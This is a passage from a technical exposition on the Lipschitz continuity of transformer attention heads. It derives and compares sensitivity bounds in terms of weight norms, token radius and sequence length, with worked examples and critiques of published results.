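The function's steepest slope is $R^2$, at $q=0$. For $R=100$, its Lipschitz constant is 10,000, which is large but holds for every query. Self-attention contains the same function, but there $R$ is part of the input, so the Lipschitz constant of the query map can be arbitrarily large.

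Baptista and colleagues apply attention to probability distributions, where the keys can form an infinite population with no bound on their size. Even if the keys are fixed, they can then be too spread out for attention to be Lipschitz in the query. To rule this out, they require the population's covariance to stay below a fixed limit after any exponential reweighting of the kind softmax performs. They call such a population strong sub-Gaussian. They also prove a partial converse, that when the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, attention is Lipschitz in the query only if the population meets this condition.

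Gaussian keys meet this condition even though they are unbounded. Reweighting a Gaussian shifts its mean but does not change its covariance, so the output is a linear function of the query.

Attention can fail to have a Lipschitz constant in the query when the keys follow a mixture of two Gaussians. Suppose half the keys have variance 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the other half have these variances reversed, and both groups are centred at zero. With $A$ the identity, a query of $(t,t)$ gives each group half the weight, and the reweighted groups have means $(2t,t)$ and $(t,2t)$. As $t$ grows, these means move apart, and the slope grows with the square of the distance between them. For any fixed finite context, the slope stays bounded because all the keys fit in some ball.

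### Letting more than the query move

By the same reasoning, attention is Lipschitz in the values if the queries and keys stay fixed, since it is then linear in the values, and Lipschitz in the keys if the queries and values stay fixed, since the scores are then linear in the keys. Lipschitz continuity fails once two of the three can grow freely. Moving a query changes the output in proportion to the spread of the keys and the spread of the values, so the effect is unbounded if either spread can grow. Moving a key changes the output in proportion to the size of the query and the distance between that key's value and the average value, so this effect is also unbounded if the values can grow.

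Newhouse and colleagues put the three effects into one bound. If $\|q\|$, $\|k\|$ and $\|v\|$ are the sizes of the queries, keys and values in their rescaled largest-token norm, and the size of a perturbation is the sum of the movements of all three, attention has the Lipschitz bound

$$\max\big(1,\ \|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big).$$

The bound on attention's sensitivity is 1 when the queries, keys and values all have size at most 1. For larger inputs, it contains a product of two of these sizes. It grows like $R$ if only one of the three sizes grows in proportion to $R$, and like $R^2$ if the values grow together with the queries or the keys. In self-attention, all three are linear functions of the same tokens, so scaling the tokens by $R$ scales all three by $R$, and sensitivity can grow like $R^2$.

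Cross-attention has a Lipschitz constant over all inputs only if its second sequence stays fixed. If both sequences vary, the keys and values can grow together, so *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* assumes that both sequences come from bounded sets when it gives a constant for this case.

### Attention without softmax

Removing the softmax separates its contribution from that of the bilinear score. The head becomes

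$$g(X)=(XAX^T)\,XW_V,$$

in which every output is a sum of products of three token entries. Multiplying the input by $R$ multiplies the output by $R^3$. Differentiating $g(RX)=R^3g(X)$ gives

$$J_g(RX)=R^2J_g(X),$$

so sensitivity grows like $R^2$ along every ray where the Jacobian is not zero, with no special configuration needed.

In the one-dimensional example with $a=1$, the first output for the sequence $(x_1,\,R,\,-R)$ is $x_1(x_1^2+2R^2)$, and its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2R^2+3x_1^2$. The table compares this derivative with that of ordinary attention at $R=100$.

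| First token $x_1$ | Derivative without softmax | Derivative with softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 6,667 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 20,000 | 0.00002 |

The softmax therefore removes the unbounded growth almost everywhere rather than causing it. Once the first token has moved a little to the right of zero, nearly all its attention weight lies on the token at 100, and the covariance that multiplies any further change in the query falls close to zero. Sensitivity remains high only in a narrow region around the point where the scores are equal.

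### Very large inputs

Castin and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Take a sequence $X$ of tokens with norm at most 1 in which every token has a unique highest-scoring token, and multiply the whole sequence by $R$. As $R$ grows, the local Lipschitz constant at $RX$ tends to a limit of at most

$$\|W_V\|_2\sqrt n,$$

which contains neither $R$ nor the score matrix. The sequences that the theorem leaves out, those with a tie for some token's highest score, have total volume zero.

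Multiplying the tokens by $R$ multiplies every score by $R^2$. If the top score in a row originally exceeds the others by at least $g > 0$, the gap becomes at least $gR^2$, and the combined weight of the other tokens is at most $(n-1)e^{-gR^2}$. The two score-path terms of the Jacobian carry a factor $R^2$, but this exponential shrinks much faster than $R^2$ grows, so both terms vanish as $R$ increases. Only the value path remains, and each output's change depends only on the token with the top score in its row. If a token has the top score in $k$ rows, moving it by 1 moves $k$ outputs by up to $\|W_V\|_2$ each, or up to $\|W_V\|_2\sqrt{k}$ in the Frobenius norm. The limit of the Jacobian's norm is $\|W_V\|_2\sqrt{k}$ for the largest such $k$, which equals $\|W_V\|_2\sqrt{n}$ when one token has the top score in all $n$ rows.

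Ties have zero volume because a tie between tokens $j$ and $k$ in row $i$ requires $x_i^TA(x_j-x_k)=0$, and a polynomial that is not identically zero vanishes only on a set of zero volume. The published proof lists two ways for a tie to arise: two tokens coincide, or $A$ sends a token to zero. It omits the case in which $A^Tx_i$ is perpendicular to $x_j-x_k$. The conclusion still holds, but the omitted case shows that sensitivity does not require a token near zero. With $A$ and $W_V$ the identity, take

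$$x_1=(3,0),\quad x_2=(6,8),\quad x_3=(6,-8).$$

Dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs because its sensitivity grows without limit as the tokens get longer. Suppose the tokens are (3, 0), (6, 8) and (6, −8), the weight matrices are identities and the scores are unscaled. The first token's scores with the three tokens are 9, 18 and 18, so it splits almost all its attention equally between the other two. A very small shift of the first token along the second axis then moves its output about 64 times as far. If all three tokens are ten times longer, that factor rises to about 6,400. It grows with the square of the tokens' length, so no single constant can bound it for all inputs.

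### Why near-ties matter

Unbounded sensitivity matters for real inputs for two reasons, although the theorem might suggest that it occurs only on inputs that never arise in practice.

The Jacobian is continuous, so inputs close enough to a tie have nearly the same local constant as the tie itself. Removing a set of zero volume therefore doesn't lower the Lipschitz constant, which is a supremum. Around the tie at $(0,100,-100)$, the local constant exceeds 6,000 throughout a region of sequences with positive volume.

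Moreover, the theorem describes what happens to one starting sequence as $R$ tends to infinity, and the $R$ needed to come close to the limit depends on that sequence. Consider $(0.001,\,1,\,-1)$, which has no tie. As the sequence grows, the derivative of its first output with respect to its first token goes up a long way before it comes down:

| $R$ | Sequence | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0.001,\,1,\,-1)$ | 1 |
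| 10 | $(0.01,\,10,\,-10)$ | 67 |
| 35 | $(0.035,\,35,\,-35)$ | 427 |
| 100 | $(0.1,\,100,\,-100)$ | 0.46 |

If the sequence starts closer to the tie, at $(\epsilon,1,-1)$ for a small $\epsilon$, the sensitivity peaks at about $0.43/\epsilon$, and the peak comes at a larger $R$. The sensitivity of each such sequence eventually falls as $R$ grows, but at every finite $R$ some sequences are near their peak.

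The sensitive region does become small. If the other tokens stay at 100 and $-100$ while the first token moves from $-100$ to $100$, its output also moves from $-100$ to $100$. The average slope is therefore 1, but more than 99.99% of the rise happens while the token is within 0.1 of zero. The slope exceeds 1 on only about 0.09% of the interval. A randomly placed token would probably miss this region, but an adversary who can choose the input would look for it.

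Castin and colleagues call their large-radius picture oversimplified, because attention rows on real data tend to be sparse but have more than one non-zero weight. Nair's measurements on GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B showed that near-ties also occur in practice. A row split almost evenly between two tokens makes the head very sensitive if the tokens have very different values and the perturbation can raise one score relative to the other.

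### Bounded inputs

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the lack of a Lipschitz constant over all inputs is not a significant limitation in practice, because a model's input space is finite and therefore bounded. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length can receive only finitely many texts, so for any trained model, all the tokens that enter a given layer lie within some radius $R$. Attention is continuously differentiable, so it is Lipschitz on the set of sequences whose tokens lie within that radius.

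But this argument proves only that a constant exists, and its size depends on $R$. With $a=1$ and three one-dimensional tokens, the constant is at least 67 for a token radius of 10 and at least 6,667 for a radius of 100. Kim and colleagues cite this dependence on the input range as a drawback of simply bounding the inputs. The radius can also change during training, because a later layer's input tokens depend on the earlier layers' weights.

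## How do weight norms and input size enter the bound?

For sequences of $n$ tokens, each of Euclidean norm at most $R$, a single attention head has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$\|W_V\|_2\Big(\sqrt n+(\sqrt n+1)\,R^2\,\|A\|_2\Big)$$

in the Frobenius norm. The bound is proportional to the norm of the value matrix. It rises linearly with the norm of the score matrix $A$ and quadratically with the token radius $R$. The proof needs only the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that points in a ball of radius $R$ have variance at most $R^2$ in every direction.

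### From moving tokens to moving outputs

Move every token $x_j$ by a small vector $\delta_j$. The score $x_i^TAx_j$ contains two tokens, so by the product rule it changes by

$$u_{ij}=x_i^TA\,\delta_j+x_j^TA^T\delta_i.$$

The $\delta_j$ term comes from the change in the key, and the $\delta_i$ term comes from the change in the query. If $i=j$, the same token supplies both the key and the query, and both terms still apply.

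Softmax converts these score changes into weight changes of $P_{ij}(u_{ij}-\bar u_i)$, where $\bar u_i$ is the average of the score changes under the weights of row $i$. Before the multiplication by $W_V$, output $i$ is the average $m_i=\sum_jP_{ij}x_j$, so it moves by

$$\sum_jP_{ij}\,\delta_j+\sum_jP_{ij}\,(u_{ij}-\bar u_i)\,x_j.$$

In the last sum we can subtract the average from the tokens instead of from the score changes, because either way the result is $\sum_jP_{ij}u_{ij}x_j-\bar u_im_i$. Output $i$ of the head therefore moves by

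$$W_V^T\Big[\sum_jP_{ij}\,\delta_j+\sum_jP_{ij}\,(x_j-m_i)\big(x_i^TA\,\delta_j+x_j^TA^T\delta_i\big)\Big].$$

The sum without $A$ is the value path, and the sum with $A$ is the score path.

A bound on the size of this movement also bounds the local Lipschitz constant at $X$. If the same bound holds at every $X$ with token radius $R$, it bounds the Lipschitz constant over that set.

### Bounding the two paths

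Column $j$ of $P$ lists the weights that token $j$ receives from each row. Let $c$ be the largest column sum. Each of the $n$ rows sums to 1, so the column sums average 1, and $c$ lies between 1 and $n$. It comes close to $n$ only if one token receives nearly all the weight from every row.

For the value path, we use the fact that the squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths:

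$$\Big\|\sum_jP_{ij}\,\delta_j\Big\|^2\le\sum_jP_{ij}\,\|\delta_j\|^2.$$

When we sum this over all outputs $i$, the coefficient of each $\|\delta_j\|^2$ is the sum of column $j$, which is at most $c$. The value path therefore changes the outputs by at most $\sqrt c\,\|\Delta\|_F$ before multiplication by $W_V$.

In the score path, the moving query contributes

$$\sum_jP_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,x_j^TA^T\delta_i=C_iA^T\delta_i,$$

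where $C_i$ is the covariance matrix of the tokens under the weights of row $i$. Its variance in the direction of a unit vector $u$ is $\sum_jP_{ij}(u^Tx_j)^2-(u^Tm_i)^2$, which cannot exceed $R^2$. So $\|C_i\|_2\le R^2$, and the contribution to output $i$ has length at most $R^2\|A\|_2\|\delta_i\|$. Each output depends here only on the movement of its own token. Summing the squares over $i$ then gives $R^2\|A\|_2\|\Delta\|_F$, with no factor for the number of tokens.

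The moving keys contribute $\sum_jP_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,x_i^TA\,\delta_j$. To limit its length, take its component along any unit vector $u$ and apply Cauchy–Schwarz with the weights $P_{ij}$:

$$\sum_jP_{ij}\,u^T(x_j-m_i)\;x_i^TA\,\delta_j\;\le\;\Big(\sum_jP_{ij}\big(u^T(x_j-m_i)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\sum_jP_{ij}\big(x_i^TA\,\delta_j\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The left factor is a standard deviation, so it is at most $R$. The right factor is at most $R\,\|A\|_2\big(\sum_jP_{ij}\|\delta_j\|^2\big)^{1/2}$, which contains the same weighted average as the value path. Summing over the outputs introduces $c$ again and gives a total of at most $\sqrt c\,R^2\|A\|_2\|\Delta\|_F$.

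The three limits add, and $W_V$ stretches the result by at most $\|W_V\|_2$:

$$\|J_f(X)\|_2\le\|W_V\|_2\Big(\sqrt c+(\sqrt c+1)\,R^2\|A\|_2\Big).$$

Replacing $c$ by $n$ gives a bound that needs no knowledge of the attention weights.

The same argument works with a mask, which only sets some attention weights to zero. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* treats fixed masks similarly, by deleting the masked entries from each row, provided every row keeps at least one entry. A key bias drops out, as it did in the full Jacobian. A query bias $b_Q$ adds the fixed vector $W_Kb_Q/\sqrt{d_k}$ to $A^Tx_i$, so one factor of $R\|A\|_2$ in the key term becomes $R\|A\|_2+\|W_Kb_Q\|/\sqrt{d_k}$.

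We can check the bound on the earlier example with the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where $R=1$ and $\|A\|_2=\ln3\approx1.10$. The attention weights are $(1/4,\,3/4)$ and $(1/2,\,1/2)$, so the column sums are 0.75 and 1.25. With $c=1.25$ the bound is 3.45, and the exact local constant is 1.15.

### Where the bound is loose

No single input reaches all three limits, so their sum is larger than any input can produce. The value path reaches $\sqrt n$ only when every row puts all its weight on the same token. In that case no row has any variance, and the score path contributes nothing. The query term reaches its limit only when a row splits its weight between tokens at opposite ends of the ball.

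We can recover part of the loss by keeping the variance in the bound. If $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the tokens in any direction, under the weights of any row, the same steps give

$$\|J_f(X)\|_2\le\|W_V\|_2\Big(\sqrt c+\sigma\,(\sigma+\sqrt c\,R)\,\|A\|_2\Big).$$

This bound reduces to the value-path term when each row attends to a single token or to identical tokens. But $\sigma$ and $c$ depend on the input, so this version describes the sensitivity at one $X$ rather than over the whole set of inputs.

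Proposition 1 of Yudin and colleagues is the closest published result. In the same setting it gives

$$\|W_V\|_2\Big(\sqrt n+2\sqrt n\,R^2\|A\|_2\Big).$$

They obtained it by slightly changing the end of their proof of a bound that keeps the attention weights, and it improves a theorem of Castin and colleagues by a constant factor. Their value path and key term agree with the ones above at $c=n$, but their query term differs. The covariance matrix is $C_i=X^TJ_iX$, where $J_i=\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^T$ is the softmax Jacobian of row $i$. Yudin and colleagues bound this product in two parts. They show that $\|X^TJ_i\|_2\le R$, then multiply by $\|X\|_2$, which can be as large as $\sqrt n\,R$. Bounding the whole product as a variance gives $R^2$ instead of $\sqrt n\,R^2$. For long sequences with a dominant score path, this makes the overall bound smaller by a factor that approaches 2.

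*A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* gives a quicker proof that self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, by setting the two inputs of cross-attention $H(X,Y)$ equal. When $X$ moves by $\Delta$, the pair $(X,X)$ moves by $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_F$, so the constant of self-attention is at most $\sqrt2$ times that of cross-attention in both inputs jointly. Adding the separate effects of $X$ and $Y$ always gives a bound at least as tight.

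### What the exponents mean for a head of realistic size

Take a head with $d=768$ and $d_k=64$, reading $n=100$ tokens with $R^2=768$. That is the squared length of a token whose entries have a root-mean-square size of 1. Let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each have spectral norm 1. Then

$$\|A\|_2\le\frac{\|W_Q\|_2\,\|W_K\|_2}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\frac18,\qquad R^2\|A\|_2\le96.$$

The number 96 has a direct meaning. No score $x_i^TAx_j$ can exceed $R^2\|A\|_2$ in size, so the scores of this head lie between $-96$ and $96$. The derived bound is

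$$10+11\times96=1{,}066,$$

and Proposition 1 gives $10+20\times96=1{,}930$. The shortcut through cross-attention, fed with the same estimates for the separate inputs, gives 1,378.

The value path contributes 10 of the 1,066, the moving query 96 and the moving keys 960. The last two terms make up the score path, which dominates because $R^2\|A\|_2$ is far above 1. Halving $\|W_V\|_2$ halves all three terms and lowers the bound to 533. Halving $\|A\|_2$ halves only the score path and lowers the bound to 538. Halving the length of the tokens divides the score path by 4 and lowers the bound to 274.

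Any bound over this set of inputs must grow at least in proportion to $R^2\|A\|_2\|W_V\|_2$. Suppose $A=vv^T/8$ for a unit vector $v$, $W_V^T$ preserves the length of $v$, and the input has one token at zero, 50 at $Rv$ and 49 at $-Rv$. As in the example with tokens of width 1, the zero token spreads its weight evenly, and its output changes with a slope of nearly $R^2\|A\|_2$. The same slope appears for other values of $R$ and other weights of this form. The local constant at this input is 95, so the Lipschitz constant for these weights lies between 95 and the upper bound of 1,066. Most of that gap comes from the factor $\sqrt n=10$ in the key term.

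The softmax temperature also enters the bound through $A$. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* divides the dot products by $d_k$ rather than $\sqrt{d_k}$, and handles any other scale by absorbing the extra factor into $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Dividing by $d_k$ lowers the largest possible score in the example from 96 to 12 and the bound from 1,066 to 142. Training could undo this by making the query and key matrices larger, so the scale means little without the norms of those matrices.

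### Query and key matrices count only through their product

The step from $\|A\|_2$ to $\|W_Q\|_2\|W_K\|_2/\sqrt{d_k}$ is always valid but can lose a great deal of accuracy. A pair of 2 by 2 matrices shows how:

$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_QW_K^T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product of the norms is 100, but the norm of the product is 1. The direction that $W_Q$ stretches most is one that $W_K$ shrinks nearly to zero. The same misalignment makes the composition rule loose for feed-forward networks.

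Many pairs of query and key matrices give the same head. If $M$ is any invertible $d_k\times d_k$ matrix, replacing $W_Q$ by $W_QM$ and $W_K$ by $W_KM^{-T}$ leaves $W_QW_K^T$ unchanged, so the scores, attention weights and outputs stay the same on every input. In the example, $M=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$ turns both matrices into the identity, and the product of their norms falls from 100 to 1, which is the norm of $W_QW_K^T$.

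The size of the loss depends on how uneven the singular values are. If $W_K$ has smallest singular value $s$, then $\|W_QW_K^T\|_2\ge s\,\|W_Q\|_2$. For random Gaussian matrices with 768 rows and 64 columns, the ratio of the smallest singular value to the largest is roughly 20 to 36, so the norm of the product is at least about 55% of the product of the norms. A head at the start of training therefore loses less than a factor of 2. Training can make the singular values much more uneven. If the true $\|A\|_2$ in the width-768 example were a tenth of its limit, the bound would fall from 1,066 to 116.

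There is little reason to accept the loss, because $\|A\|_2$ is easy to compute. The power method needs only products of $A$ and its transpose with vectors, and each product takes two multiplications by thin matrices, without forming the full $768\times768$ matrix.

The same freedom matters for anyone who tries to control sensitivity during training. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, add to the training loss a penalty on each matrix separately,

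$$\lambda\big(\|W_Q\|_2^2+\|W_K\|_2^2+\|W_V\|_2^2\big).$$

If the query and key matrices each have norm 1, their combined penalty is $2\lambda$. Multiplying $W_Q$ by 10 and dividing $W_K$ by 10 raises the penalty to $100.01\lambda$, although the head still computes the same function and has the same true Lipschitz constant. The penalty therefore depends on how scale is split between the two matrices, which does not affect the function.

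This objection has a limit, since training is free to change the split. For any pair of matrices with a given $A$,

$$\|W_Q\|_2^2+\|W_K\|_2^2\ge2\,\|W_Q\|_2\|W_K\|_2\ge2\sqrt{d_k}\,\|A\|_2,$$

and equality holds for a balanced split, which gives each matrix the square roots of the singular values of $W_QW_K^T$. At its best split, then, the separate penalty is a penalty on $\|A\|_2$. Away from that split, part of the pressure goes into rebalancing the two matrices, which does nothing for the sensitivity of the head.

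In their appendix, Hu and colleagues allow different coefficients $\lambda_q$, $\lambda_k$ and $\lambda_v$ because the three matrices play "distinct and non-interchangeable roles". This is right for the value matrix. For the query and key matrices, the smallest possible penalty at a given $A$ is $2\sqrt{\lambda_q\lambda_k}\,\sqrt{d_k}\,\|A\|_2$, so only the product $\lambda_q\lambda_k$ matters once the split of $A$ between them has settled. The individual coefficients can still influence the course of training, because the size of a gradient step depends on the split.

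### Keeping the attention weights in the bound

The bounds in $R$ assume the worst about the attention weights. Theorem 3 of Yudin and colleagues keeps them:

$$\|J_f(X)\|_2\le\|W_V\|_2\Big(\|P\|_2+2\,\|X\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i\|J_i\|_2\Big).$$

Here $\|P\|_2$ and $\|X\|_2$ are the spectral norms of the full matrix of attention weights and of the input. The sensitivity of the softmax in row $i$ is $\|J_i\|_2$, which is at most 1/2.

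The proof follows a perturbation $\Delta$ through the layer. With the attention weights fixed, the averages move by $P\Delta$, whose size is at most $\|P\|_2\|\Delta\|_F$. This bound is at least as tight as the one with $\sqrt c$ in the derivation above, since $\|P\|_2\le\sqrt c$. When the queries move, the scores in row $i$ change by $XA^T\delta_i$, which has length at most $\|X\|_2\|A\|_2\|\delta_i\|$. When the keys move, the full table of scores changes by $XA\Delta^T$, which has size at most $\|X\|_2\|A\|_2\|\Delta\|_F$. In either case, the softmax multiplies the size of the change by at most $\max_i\|J_i\|_2$, and averaging the tokens with the changed weights multiplies it by at most another $\|X\|_2$. The bounds for the queries and keys are equal, so their sum has a factor of 2.

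The input now enters through $\|X\|_2$ rather than $R$, and these can differ widely. For 100 tokens of length $R$, $\|X\|_2^2$ is $R^2$ if the tokens are mutually perpendicular and $100R^2$ if they all lie along one line. Theorem 3 uses more information about the weights than a bound in $R$ does, but it treats the softmax and the tokens separately, so it cannot account for cases where a softmax row divides its weight between nearly identical tokens.

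Three inputs to the width-768 head show the consequences. In each case, $n=100$, $\|A\|_2=1/8$, $\|W_V\|_2=1$, every token has norm at most $R=\sqrt{768}$, and $W_V$ preserves the relevant directions.

| Tokens | Exact local constant | Theorem 3 of Yudin and colleagues | Derived bound with the actual $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at $Rv$ and 98 at $-Rv$ | 1.0 | 9,601 | 193 |
| 100 perpendicular tokens, all weights equal | 1.6 | 2.9 | 193 |
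| 1 at zero, 50 at $Rv$ and 49 at $-Rv$ | 95 | 389 | 193 |

In the top row, $A=vv^T/8$, and each token gives nearly all its weight to its own cluster. The two tokens at $Rv$ split their weight evenly, so the softmax is at its most sensitive, but they are identical, so moving weight between them does not change the output. Theorem 3 multiplies the softmax sensitivity of 1/2 by the full size of the input, which makes its bound too large by a factor of nearly 10,000. The $\sigma$ version of the derived bound gives 1 because no row has appreciable variance.

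When the tokens are perpendicular, Theorem 3 gives a tighter bound than the derived one. In the example, $A=uw^T/8$, where the unit vector $u$ is perpendicular to every token and $w$ points from one token towards another. All scores are then zero, so the weights are equal and the softmax has sensitivity 1/100, while $\|X\|_2^2$ is only 768. Theorem 3 is within a factor of 2 of the true value. The derived bound is looser because it still covers tokens at opposite ends of the ball.

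Both bounds hold at every input, so one can compute both and use the smaller. However, Theorem 3 describes the sensitivity only at one $X$, and Yudin and colleagues extend it to a neighbourhood by continuity. This is not enough to certify a perturbation of a given size, because the attention weights can change between $X$ and the perturbed input, and a row that is concentrated at $X$ may come near a tie. If nothing restricts the attention weights, the worst-case values are $\|P\|_2=\sqrt n$, $\|J_i\|_2=1/2$ and $\|X\|_2^2=nR^2$. With these values, Theorem 3 gives 9,610 for the head of width 768, compared with 1,066 from the derived bound.

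Yudin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound in their theorem can grow faster with $n$ than bounds of the other type. They argue that the softmax factor is usually far below 1/2 on real attention maps, which more than offsets the faster growth.

### An older bound in the size of the whole input

The bound of Hu and colleagues also comes from the Jacobian of a head. It covers all inputs within a distance $\delta_0$ of a given $X_0$, in the Frobenius norm:

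$$n(n+1)\,\big(\|X_0\|_F+\delta_0\big)^2\Big(\|W_V\|_2\|W_Q\|_2\|W_K\|_2+\|W_V\|_2\Big).$$

As before, each weight norm enters to the first power and the input size enters squared. But the bound becomes very large as the number of tokens $n$ increases. It grows quadratically in $n$ for fixed $\|X_0\|_F$, and cubically if every token has norm $R$, because then $\|X_0\|_F^2=nR^2$. The formula also omits the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, although the paper's definition of attention includes it.

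| Bound | Two-token example | Head of width 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3 of Yudin and colleagues | 2.13 | at most 9,610 |
| Derived bound | 3.45 | 1,066 |
| Proposition 1 of Yudin and colleagues | 4.52 | 1,930 |
| Hu and colleagues, at $\delta_0=0$ | 25.2 | 1.55 billion |

For the two-token example, whose exact local constant is 1.15, the derived bound uses the actual column sum. For the width-768 head, it uses $c=n$, and every token has length $R$.

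As printed, the inequality also fails for very small inputs. When $X_0$ is zero, all the scores are zero and each output is the plain average of the values. The local Lipschitz constant there is exactly $\|W_V\|_2$, but the printed bound goes to zero with $\delta_0$. The printed bound mistakenly multiplies both the score path and the value path by the squared input size, although the value path does not depend on the size of the tokens. With 100 tokens and unit weight norms, the bound fails once $\|X\|_F$ drops below about 0.007. Inputs in practice are thousands of times larger, and for $\|X\|_F \geq 1$ the derived bound implies the one of Hu and colleagues. To be valid for all inputs, the formula must omit the squared input size from the term that contains $\|W_V\|_2$ alone.

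These comparisons depend on how each bound measures the input. The largest token norm is at most $\|X\|_2$, which is at most $\|X\|_F$, which is at most $\sqrt n$ times the largest token norm. In their review, Luo and colleagues compare the bounds of Hu, Castin and Yudin, but they state Castin's bound for a limit on the norm of the whole input, whereas the original limits the norm of each token. Their version is true because limiting the whole input also limits every token, but it covers far fewer inputs. To cover 100 tokens of length $R$, it needs a radius of $10R$, which makes the score path's contribution to the bound 100 times larger.

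### Several heads and the output matrix

A layer joins its heads and multiplies the result by $W_O$. If $W_O^{(h)}$ is the block of $W_O$ that acts on head $h$, the layer computes

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}P^{(h)}X\,W_V^{(h)}W_O^{(h)},$$

which is how Castin and colleagues define multi-head attention, up to notation. Each summand is a single head whose value matrix is $W_V^{(h)}W_O^{(h)}$. Adding the bounds for the heads gives, for the whole layer,

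$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big\|W_V^{(h)}W_O^{(h)}\big\|_2\Big(\sqrt n+(\sqrt n+1)\,R^2\,\|A^{(h)}\|_2\Big).$$

The value and output matrices can be rescaled against each other, just as the query and key matrices can. Multiplying $W_V^{(h)}$ by 10 and dividing $W_O^{(h)}$ by 10 changes neither the layer nor a bound that uses the norm of their product. A penalty on $W_V$ alone, like the one in *SpecFormer*, does not limit the layer's sensitivity if the output matrix can grow to compensate.

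When the heads write to different directions, the earlier rule for joined heads, $\|W_O\|_2$ times the square root of the sum of the squared head bounds, gives a tighter bound than adding over heads. With 12 heads, a bound of 1,066 for each and an orthogonal $W_O$, it gives 3,693 for the layer, whereas the plain sum gives 12,792. Yudin and colleagues, who leave out the output matrix, derive the square-root form in their proof, then relax it to the sum because a sum over heads suits the training penalty they build on it. The plain sum can also be tighter. If $W_O$ zeroed out all heads but one, the plain sum would give 1,066 for the layer, and the square-root rule would still give 3,693.

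## Does the bound grow with the number of tokens?

For an attention head with $n$ input tokens, the Lipschitz constant can grow like $\sqrt n$ in the Frobenius norm, which adds up the movement of all tokens, but stays below a limit independent of $n$ in the largest-token norm. The results differ because a change to one token can reappear in every output, and the Frobenius norm includes all of these changes while the largest-token norm includes only the largest.

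### One token read by many

The growth comes from the factor $\sqrt c$ in the derived bound, where $c$ is the largest total weight that any token receives. If every row gives all its weight to the same token, then $c=n$, and moving that token moves all $n$ outputs.

Length alone does not cause the growth. If every row spreads its weight evenly, each token receives a total weight of 1, and each output's copy of a perturbation to that token is scaled by $1/n$. In Castin and colleagues' example of $n$ identical tokens, the local Lipschitz constant is 1 for every $n$. Some variants of attention use Sinkhorn normalisation to give every token a total weight of 1, rescaling the rows and columns of the weight matrix until each sums to 1. For such heads, *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) proves a Frobenius bound that does not depend on the sequence length.

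For ordinary attention, the main theorem of Castin and colleagues covers all sequences of $n$ tokens with norm at most $R$:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|_2\Big(\|A\|_2^2R^4(4n+1)+n\Big)^{1/2}.$$

For the width-768 head from the earlier examples, with $n=100$, $R^2\|A\|_2=96$ and $\|W_V\|_2=1$, this bound is 3,330. The paper's bound for masked attention has $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$ and is 1,671 for the same head.

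The bounds do not show that a mask halves the sensitivity, because the published proof of the unmasked theorem also gives $n+1$. The 4 in that theorem is therefore unnecessary, and 1,671 is valid for both kinds of attention. The derived bound of 1,066 comes from the same three terms, which are 10 for the value path, 96 for the moving query and 960 for the moving keys. Castin and colleagues combine them through the inequality $(a+b+c)^2\le3(a^2+b^2+c^2)$, which is exact only when the terms are equal. These terms are far from equal, so adding them directly gives the smaller bound.

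With a causal mask, a change to token $j$ can affect only the $n-j+1$ outputs from position $j$ onward. This number falls from $n$ for the first token to 1 for the last.

### Sequences that reach the rate

An upper bound proportional to $\sqrt n$ does not show that the Lipschitz constant grows at that rate. Castin and colleagues supply a lower bound for heads in which $W_V$ is the identity:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-2R^2\gamma}}.$$

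Here $\gamma$ is the greater of the absolute value of the most negative real eigenvalue of $A$ and one eighth of its largest positive real eigenvalue.

The proof sets one token against $n-1$ identical ones. Suppose $-\gamma$ is an eigenvalue of $A$ with unit eigenvector $u$. Put one token at $Ru$ and all the others at $-Ru$. Each of the others has score $\gamma R^2$ with the lone token and $-\gamma R^2$ with every token of its own group. The lone token therefore gets a weight of

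$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-2\gamma R^2}}$$

in each of their rows. Moving it along $u$ moves $n-1$ outputs by at least this fraction of the distance, which gives the lower bound. With a positive eigenvalue, the $n-1$ tokens sit at $Ru/2$ instead, so the score gap is smaller and the factor of an eighth appears.

As long as $n\le1+e^{2R^2\gamma}$, the lone token holds at least half the weight in each of those rows, and the Lipschitz constant is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$. This condition is mild, since a sequence of a million tokens satisfies it once $R^2\gamma$ reaches 6.9. Castin and colleagues report that $R^2\gamma$ is on the order of $10^2$ to $10^3$ in BERT, a text-encoding model from 2018, and in GPT-2. Their appendix plots the factor only for BERT, for three heads in each layer and five 50-token extracts from *Alice in Wonderland*.

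The growth does not require $A$ to have real eigenvalues. A 90-degree rotation of the plane has none, but its spectral norm is 1. For any non-zero $A$, there are unit vectors $u$ and $w$ with $u^TAw=\|A\|_2$. If one token is at $Rw$ and the rest are at $Ru/2$, each of the others has a score of $R^2\|A\|_2/2$ with the lone token and at most $R^2\|A\|_2/4$ with the others. The gap is at least $R^2\|A\|_2/4$, which is 24 for the width-768 head, large enough for the growth to continue to about 26 billion tokens.

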